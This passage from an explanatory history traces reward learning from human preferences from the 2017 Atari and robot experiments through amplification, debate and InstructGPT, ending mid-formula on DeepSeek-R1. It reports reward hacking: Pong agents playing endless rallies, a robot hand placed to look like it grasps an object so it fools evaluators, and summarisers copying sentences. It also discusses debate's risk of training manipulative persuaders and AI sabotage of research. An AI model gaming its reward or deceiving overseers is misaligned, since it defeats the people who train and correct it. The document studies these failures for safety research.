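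Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person can press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. In the example, the probability becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.708$, and the loss for the expected answer rises slightly to 0.345. The adjustment matters much more when the model is confident. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the person picks the second clip by mistake, the original formula gives a loss of about 10, so one slip could distort the whole fit. The adjusted formula gives a loss of about 3.

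Wrong answers remained a weakness of such methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two later programs, one of them a new version of the 2017 method, with simulated teachers who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both programs often performed poorly, and label smoothing, a related correction that makes the recorded answers less certain, did not help.

The comparisons do not determine the reward's overall level. If two clips have the same length, adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted probability the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

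### Choosing which clips to show

People can watch only a small part of what a new policy does, so the choice of clips matters. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so a sample could repeat some comparisons and omit others. The program put the three models' predictions on the same scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward.

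The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it would show and selected those for which the three models' predictions varied most. For example, if the models put the probability that a person will prefer the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, either choice will contradict at least one prediction. If all three put it at 0.5, the program is unlikely to select the pair, because all three rate the clips about equally good.

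Disagreement is only a rough guide to how useful an answer will be, and the benefit of choosing pairs by it seems to depend on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues later found it clearly better than random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, although they used a different learning algorithm and simulated teachers.

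The program collected more comparisons early in training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy that moved at random. After that, the rate gradually fell to half its initial level after two million time steps. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for behaviour that the agent had yet to learn. Lee and colleagues found little advantage in such schedules over a constant rate.

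### Training a policy on a changing reward

In an ordinary game, the reward for a given event stays the same throughout training, but here it changes whenever the program updates the reward model. An algorithm like DQN reuses stored experience, so the rewards recorded in it would become out of date. PEBBLE, one of the programs that Lee and colleagues tested, avoids this by recalculating the rewards for all its stored experience after every update.

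Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which learn from fresh experience and had already worked with changing rewards. They chose A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari, a version of DeepMind's A3C in which parallel copies of the agent update the policy together. They chose TRPO (trust region policy optimization) for the robots because it limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept settings that had worked for ordinary RL, except that they adjusted TRPO's bonus for varied actions because TRPO can explore too little when the reward changes.

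### Simulated robots and Atari games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. They compared three sources of reward: the task's true reward, a reward model fitted to human answers, and a reward model fitted to simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. People answered 700 questions per task.

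With answers to 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although its progress was less steady. Human answers were usually only slightly less effective than simulated ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task.

On the Ant task, the robot learned considerably better from human answers than from simulated ones. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this apparently helped it learn to walk. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

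Surprisingly, agents trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward that had generated those answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, and so guides the agent earlier, much like the shaped reward in Dota 2. In the conference version, they add that the cause may be something simpler, such as a change in the scale of the rewards or in the bonus for varied actions.

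The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 questions for each of seven games, the same seven that DeepMind had used in 2013. The simulated answers show how well the method worked when nobody made mistakes:

| Game | Simulated answers compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but learned more slowly |
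| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never caught up |
| Enduro | Hard to learn from either |

On most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and the irregular pace at which the answers arrived. The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human answers never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

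In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for overtaking, and an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it has little to learn from. The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call the Enduro result superhuman in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work. The paper makes the more modest claim that the result matched DQN's. The announcement also reports that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout, while the paper describes real improvement on Breakout with simulated answers.

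Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the results with simulated answers are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Deep RL varies a great deal between runs, as Irpan's pendulum test showed. The successes on Ant and Enduro have a plausible explanation, but one run of each isn't enough to tell how often they would happen again. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The overall finding is more secure, since learning from human answers worked on most of the fifteen tasks.

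An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, provides some further support. It trained agents to play Pong from simulated preferences and to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human preferences.

### The backflip

A task with a known reward is useful for measurement but does not need a reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained three behaviours for which the simulators had no reward, and gave the feedback for each one themselves.

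In the best-known example, a robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A second robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars for much of the time instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

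According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person answered questions about the backflip. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that experience. OpenAI counts the answers as roughly 900 bits of information, about as much as one sentence of plain text.

LeCun had objected that rewards contain too little information to train a large network. The backflip experiment avoided this problem by using human comparisons only to train a small reward model, with two layers of 64 units, to identify the goal. The reward model then gave the policy a reward at every step, and the policy learned to jump, turn and land by practicing in the simulator. The method reduces the human effort needed but not the amount of practice, so it still depends on a simulator or some other easy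 source of attempts.

The paper states that it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours. But OpenAI's announcement includes one for the backflip, which the team wrote in two hours:

$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $v$ measures how strongly its motors push in the direction its joints are moving, and $s$ is its backward speed. A robot trained on this formula learned to flip. OpenAI considered its flip much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback and published animations of both. However, the same team trained and judged both robots, and nobody measured elegance. The backflip is therefore good evidence that comparisons can be quicker and easier than writing a reward, but it isn't an example of a task whose reward nobody can write.

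### What happened when the questions stopped

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used simulated answers in these tests, so human error played no role. The most important result came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training and then leaving the reward model unchanged.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the opponent misses. Agents trained on early comparisons alone sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any. They played extremely long rallies in which they kept repeating the same sequence.

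An untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips contain a lot of information about missing and little about winning a point. Suppose the resulting reward model gives +1 for returning the ball, −5 for missing it and 0 for scoring. An agent that returns the ball 50 times without scoring earns a predicted reward of 50. If it wins the point on its third shot, it earns only 3 before starting a new rally. As the agent improves, endless rallies earn the highest predicted reward, even though a person would immediately prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

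The agent had about 5,000 labels, almost as many as the 5,500 in the ordinary version, and all were correct, but they described behaviour the agent had since left behind. DeepMind classed the rallies as reward hacking in its announcement. Leike and colleagues explain there that once feedback stops, the reward model's estimates for new situations are unchecked, and training steers the agent towards situations where the estimate is too high. A learned reward is therefore still a proxy, and training will find its errors as it finds those in a hand-written one. With continued feedback, people can correct the errors as the agent reaches them.

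Even then, the final reward model may be reliable only for the agent it was trained with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes earlier research in which reward models learned during training failed when researchers used them to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy can take a different path and reach situations that people were never asked to judge. The 2025 paper tested a method that uses human preferences to repair a hand-written proxy reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards still performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had.

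Christiano and colleagues also tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons between clips or from the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. Neither approach was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to its sign. They had preferred comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

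Clips also worked better than single frames. A longer clip provides more information per question but less per frame watched. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which answering time became proportional to length.

### The cost of human judgement

An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one GPU and cost around $25. Giving 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of questions further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour.

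Without a reward model, human feedback would have cost far more. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps at 15 steps per second of play. Watching all of it at normal speed would take a person about 926 hours and cost roughly $6,700 at the same wage. In 5,500 comparisons, people saw 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. This agrees with the paper's figure of less than 1%, but DeepMind's announcement gives about 0.1%.

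The $36 paid for answers to questions that almost anyone can answer in a few seconds. Comparing two surgical plans would require a surgeon, so labour would again cost far more than computing, and short clips would leave out most of what the surgeon needs to judge the plans.

A clip can also mislead the people judging it. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned to reward the appearance of grasping. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge how far the hand was from the object.

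## From one method to a research programme, 2018 to 2019

The people fooled by the robot that only appeared to grasp an object could have seen their mistake from a better angle. A better view may not help when agents are more capable than the people overseeing them. Someone who can't follow a mathematical proof can't say which of two proofs is better, however clearly they are written. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published three proposals for such cases. In recursive reward modelling, trained agents help people evaluate the next agent. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and the model learns to give the same answers alone. In debate, two agents argue in front of a human judge.

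### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

The 2017 method also had weaknesses in tasks that people could judge well. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to fix both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by first showing the agent how a person plays.

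An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, or roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The agent, a descendant of DQN, first imitated these recordings and then learned from an annotator's comparisons of clips, as in 2017. In some runs the program also generated comparisons by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the early agent and marking the expert's as better.

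Six of the games came from the 2017 experiment. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard for agents to explore without help. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work. Most runs used simulated answers, and the rest used answers from contractors.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Pong and Enduro, the agent played better than the expert it had imitated, and its average score in Pong was about 19, compared with the expert's −8.

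The same algorithm often did much better when it could train on the true score. In Hero it reached 106,000 points, compared with 35,000 from the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the annotator had judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Choices between two clips also convey the size of a reward poorly. The annotator gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is shown against one worth 11 or one worth 100.

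Human answers were clearly worse than simulated ones in three games, partly because the contractors tried to guide the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The reward model had learned what the contractors favoured, and the fault lay in those preferences rather than in accidental wrong answers.

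Ibarz and colleagues then took the finished reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was already trained, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The reward models were reasonably accurate over long stretches of play but less so from moment to moment, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong time.

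The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. The endless rallies in Pong had already suggested the need for continued feedback, but the new test was stronger evidence because the researchers had used each model to train a successful player before freezing it. Continued feedback still depends on an annotator who can recognise an exploit in a 1.7-second clip.

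### Separating what to do from how to do it

In the same month, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this method the centre of a research agenda. The goal was to build agents that behave as their users intend. A reward model would learn what the user wants, and an agent trained with RL would learn how to achieve it.

This division makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent behaves badly, researchers can check the reward model against the user's judgements to see whether the agent had the wrong goal or pursued the right goal badly. They can also swap in a better RL algorithm without teaching the goal again. The user judges only results and leaves the agent to work out which of its actions produced them, an arrangement Leike and colleagues consider important for superhuman performance.

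One of the agenda's two assumptions is that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other vague concepts from examples, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. One well-known example from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. This can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because someone who can't answer the question can't tell whether "yes" is right. Leike and colleagues argue that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to find.

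"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" did not present its agenda as a guaranteed solution, and it left aside whose preferences an agent should follow. It called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. Besides continued feedback, it suggested training other agents to search for loopholes and asking users about imagined situations before the agent reaches them. It also suggested blocking some actions outright instead of penalising them, because an agent can make up for a penalty with a larger reward later.

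This was a plan for reward-trained agents, but Leike and colleagues also saw a use for existing films and writing, which contain a lot of information about what people intend. They estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

### Judging a novel with trained helpers

Reward modelling on its own doesn't help when the user can't judge the result. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains an agent on a task that is easy to judge, and this agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task. The second helps with a third, and so on. An agent might help by summarising the result, providing a relevant fact or solving part of the problem.

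Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the agent needed 5,500 comparisons between pairs of novels, as many comparisons as an agent learning an Atari game needed in 2017, one person would have to read for about 73,000 hours, or almost 37 years of full-time work.

The proposed helpers would summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can judge whether a helper does them well. To train the summariser, for instance, a person could read one chapter and choose the better of two summaries. If a helper that looks for contradictions reported that a character dies in chapter 3 and speaks in chapter 20, a person could check this by reading the two passages.

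Once the helpers are reliable, the writer produces two novels. The person reads the helpers' reports, looks up any doubtful passages and picks the better book. A reward model learns from these choices, and the writer trains on its predictions. If the reports take ten minutes per novel, 5,500 comparisons take about 1,800 hours, less than a year's work.

The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the writer can earn a high reward by copying a good book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of checks and another look for gaps in it. This would probably catch plagiarism, but it might not catch a novel with a sound plot, consistent characters and clean prose that nobody enjoys, because that fault isn't in any one part.

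### Amplification as a search led by a person

AlphaGo Zero improved by training its network to predict the results of its own slower search. Paul Christiano's proposal has the same structure, but a person leads the search. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The combined answer should be better than any the model could produce by itself. The model is then trained to give such answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

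Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) argues that researchers could try out safety ideas directly in AlphaGo Zero's design. He thought this might solve much of the problem if powerful AI "by good fortune" turned out to look like AlphaGo Zero.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write the human as $H$, the model as $X$, and the two working together as $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Each round of training aims for

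$$X_{\text{new}} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_{\text{old}})$$

At first the model answers at random, which doesn't help the human, so it learns only what a person can answer unaided. Once it can handle simple subquestions, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those next.

One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The person could ask the copies which design costs more, which serves more people and what might go wrong with each. The copies can divide these questions further, for example by asking which routes would be overcrowded. The person decides how much an extra route is worth, and the model has to learn this judgement along with the facts. In Go the rules determine who has won, but here the goal is defined only by how the person divides the question and combines the answers.

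The experiments used five artificial problems. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after following the table for up to 63 steps. The program splits a 16-step question into two 8-step questions, with the second starting where the first ends. A model that can already answer 8-step questions can therefore provide the answers it needs to learn 16-step ones.

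Amplification solved all five problems with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers, although it took about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that people can usefully divide real questions.

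Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out a limit of the comparison between IDA and AlphaGo Zero. People judge a Go program on a single scale and rarely separate what it can do from what it is trying to do. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that repeated search and training can make a system more capable, but little evidence that they preserve a person's intentions, because in Go the result of every game corrects the program.

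### Debate in front of a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, took another idea from Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is good, but can count the score after two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end. In the debates they proposed, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so they can train by self-play.

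Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may not have known any of this, but they can judge the last point. The agents don't need to list every advantage of both places, because each has a reason to raise the objection that matters most.

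The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, telling the truth is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues support the claim with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's answer can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect play and enough rounds of debate, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger.

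For example, suppose an agent claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. It also has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if its two counts add up to 169, at least one must be wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the first agent divides that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

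Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. In the debates, two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. For each image, the lying agent could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest agent had to beat every one.

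| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest agent wins, liar may change its claim | Honest agent wins, liar must keep to its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did much better with pixels chosen by the debaters, even though the dishonest debater had picked half of them. When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point out a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

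The experiment was also easier than a real debate, because the agents could reveal misleading pixels but could not make false statements. They chose pixels by tree search, with full access to the judge, rather than learning to debate. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each side could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but had only played informally.

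*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the Go programs as some evidence that debate could compete with other methods on a wider range of tasks. But the rules of Go determine the winner without error, and the main uncertainty about debate is whether people are good enough judges.

### Errors that build up, and safe parts in an unsafe whole

Recursive reward modelling and amplification both use each generation of agents to train the next, so mistakes could build up. If each generation preserved 95% of the correct judgements of the one before, only about 60% would be left after ten generations. If three helpers with independent errors voted at each stage, the majority would be right about 99.3% of the time, and about 93% of the correct judgements would be left after ten generations. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting among them helps much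 less.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate. They suggest using groups of agents and training agents to look for each other's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of the problem in their artificial tasks. Accuracy dropped slightly with each further level of subquestions, because one correct answer required several correct subanswers. The model still learned the tasks, but the basic facts in them were always available and correct.

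Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in a critique of amplification published by MIRI. He imagined a system whose parts carry out an advanced method for training neural networks without understanding it. The parts can't tell whether the system is using the method for good or evil, so a system made of well-meaning parts can still be dangerous. He thought amplification needed some narrower assumption that was true, and he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind.

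Defenders of amplification replied that nobody would have to make a very powerful system safe all at once. Each new model would be only slightly more capable than the safe system overseeing it, so the aim was to preserve safety through many small steps. This assumed that the first system was safe, and a sceptic could answer that a learner powerful enough to start the process might already develop goals of its own. Training a model to copy the human-led search could also introduce faults that the search didn't have. The suggested remedies, such as testing the model on inputs designed to make it fail, were themselves research problems.

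### Judges who can be misled

The first worry Irving and colleagues list about debate is that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. It might be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. It answers that the opponent can win by exposing a deception, and that short statements leave little room for manipulation. The paper considers rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but this would let them agree on the same lie. It also notes that ordinary RL agents can already learn to fool whatever provides their reward. This is true, but an agent that has trained against human judges for millions of debates may have had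 far more practice at persuading people.

Leike and colleagues called the MNIST results promising, but wanted evidence that the advantage of honesty extends beyond statements that are easy to check, and that people can judge debaters more persuasive than themselves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a gap in the original theory, which assumed an honest agent that could simulate an exponential number of steps. In the paper's new versions of debate, the honest agent needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest agent can still use exponentially many. These changes don't improve the human's ability to judge.

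In 2025 the case for debate still depended on unsolved problems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. An argument that the system is safe would need four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The paper lists the research needed to make this argument convincing.

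*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) keeps the evidence, position and conclusion the same in its instructions to the debaters, but varies how the argument gets from the evidence to the conclusion. A judge who responded only to the evidence would reach the same decision each time.

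## What became of the template: language models and the return of reinforcement learning

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require people and models to exchange explanations, which the game-playing agents of 2018 could not do. In 2019 OpenAI applied the reward-modelling method from the backflip experiment to a network already trained to generate text.

DeepMind's Atari agent set a template with four parts: an agent that acts, a numerical reward, experience that is easy to generate, and a lot of computing power. Language models kept all four in some form, but most of the computing power went into predicting human text, the reward was used only at the end of training, and for several years the agent did little more than answer one request at a time.

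### Applying human preferences to text

A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of human writing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and used people's choices to change what it wrote. The team included Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 experiment.

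In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical detail in the other. In the other two tasks, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. People read the text, saw four outputs and picked the best one. Offering four at once made better use of the time they had spent reading.

The reward model began as a copy of the language model, because it had to understand text in order to judge it. It gives each output a number $r$, and the predicted probability that a person picks output $i$ is

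$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to four. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, then trained the policy to write outputs with a high predicted reward.

For the two style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough. People preferred the new model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Training with 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. An Atari game had also needed about 5,000, although the agent's network was far smaller. GPT-2 could already write a cheerful sentence, so the comparisons probably only had to show which of its possible outputs should become more common.

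### The penalty for drifting

Training on the reward alone ruined the writing. In one test, the reward came from a program that rated how positive a text was, and the model ended up producing strings such as "easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty whenever the policy moved away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

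Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ is the output, $\rho$ is the original language model and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if both models are equally likely to write the output, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to write it than the original was.

Suppose the reward model gives a sensible summary 2 points and overrates a garbled one at 3, because it was not trained on such text. The policy gives the sensible summary the same probability as the original model does, but makes the garbled one a million times more likely. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 1.38 and the garbled summary scores 1.62, less than the sensible one. With $\beta = 0.03$, the penalty is only 0.41 and the garbled summary still scores higher, at 2.59. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for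 the news articles and 0.03 for the Reddit posts.

The endless rallies in Pong had shown that training can push an agent into situations where the reward model is wrong. The drift penalty makes this less likely by keeping the policy's output close to the kind of text people have judged. AlphaStar's training had used a similar penalty to keep its play close to human play.

The penalty also limits what the reward can do. The policy that maximises $R$ is

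$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, if one output scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. A text that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. In principle, then, the method only changes how often the model writes things it could already have written.

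While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to write text that people would rate poorly. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same error reversed the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

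### Summaries that copied the source

Summaries were harder. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. It did choose which sentences to copy, usually skipping greetings and other preliminaries.

People preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news comparisons.

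One advantage of copying is that a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries were accurate, because it often swapped names or joined unrelated sentences. The instructions told people to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

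That does not explain why people preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries by human writers. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some workers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, and with the hired workers less than half the time. The reward model learned the workers' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted, as had happened in Pong when contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring.

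### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it to do what people asked, in three steps:

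1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests. Nine answers give 36 pairs to compare. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the imitation model to increase the predicted reward on 31,000 requests from customers, with the drift penalty.

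The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 first received examples of how to respond. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

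The small model had improved in how it used its existing abilities, but it held no more knowledge than the large one. On one test of truthfulness, it scored slightly lower than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The improvement took relatively little computing. The RL-trained model with 175 billion parameters required 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training and 770 for OpenAI Five's network updates alone.

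For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the reward model and PPO but dropped the games and training from scratch. It also dropped most of what had made the game programs agents. An action in Dota 2 changes the situation the program faces next, whereas an InstructGPT episode ended once the model had answered a request and received a reward. This was very different from the older path to AGI that Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, recalled later that year.

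The learned reward still had faults. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward modesty about what the model knew, and they suspect this led the reward model to favour hedging in general.

### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to the commercial success of language models at that stage. He thinks imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. Richard Ngo credits RLHF with a much larger part in ChatGPT's success.

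InstructGPT provides some evidence on this. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred its answers to those of the model that had only imitated human answers, so "nearly as well" seems too strong as a description of quality. The commercial question remains open, because nobody released the imitation model as a free chatbot to see whether it would attract as many users, and GPT-3's abilities came from its pretraining in either case. Both men also have a stake in the answer. Christiano helped invent the method, and Ngo's case against safety researchers is stronger if the method was decisive.

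### Rewards that a program can check

A reward model is useful when nobody can calculate the reward. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check the model's answer against it, which gives the kind of reward that games had supplied. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train a language model called R1-Zero.

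DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the stage in which a model imitates human answers. Its researchers thought that human examples of reasoning might limit the model, much as Silver and colleagues had thought human games might limit AlphaGo Zero. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning followed by a final result. A program checked whether the result was correct, or ran the answer against tests if it was computer code. The program also checked that the reasoning and the result were in the right format, but the rules put no other constraint on the reasoning.

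The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the 16 answers with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

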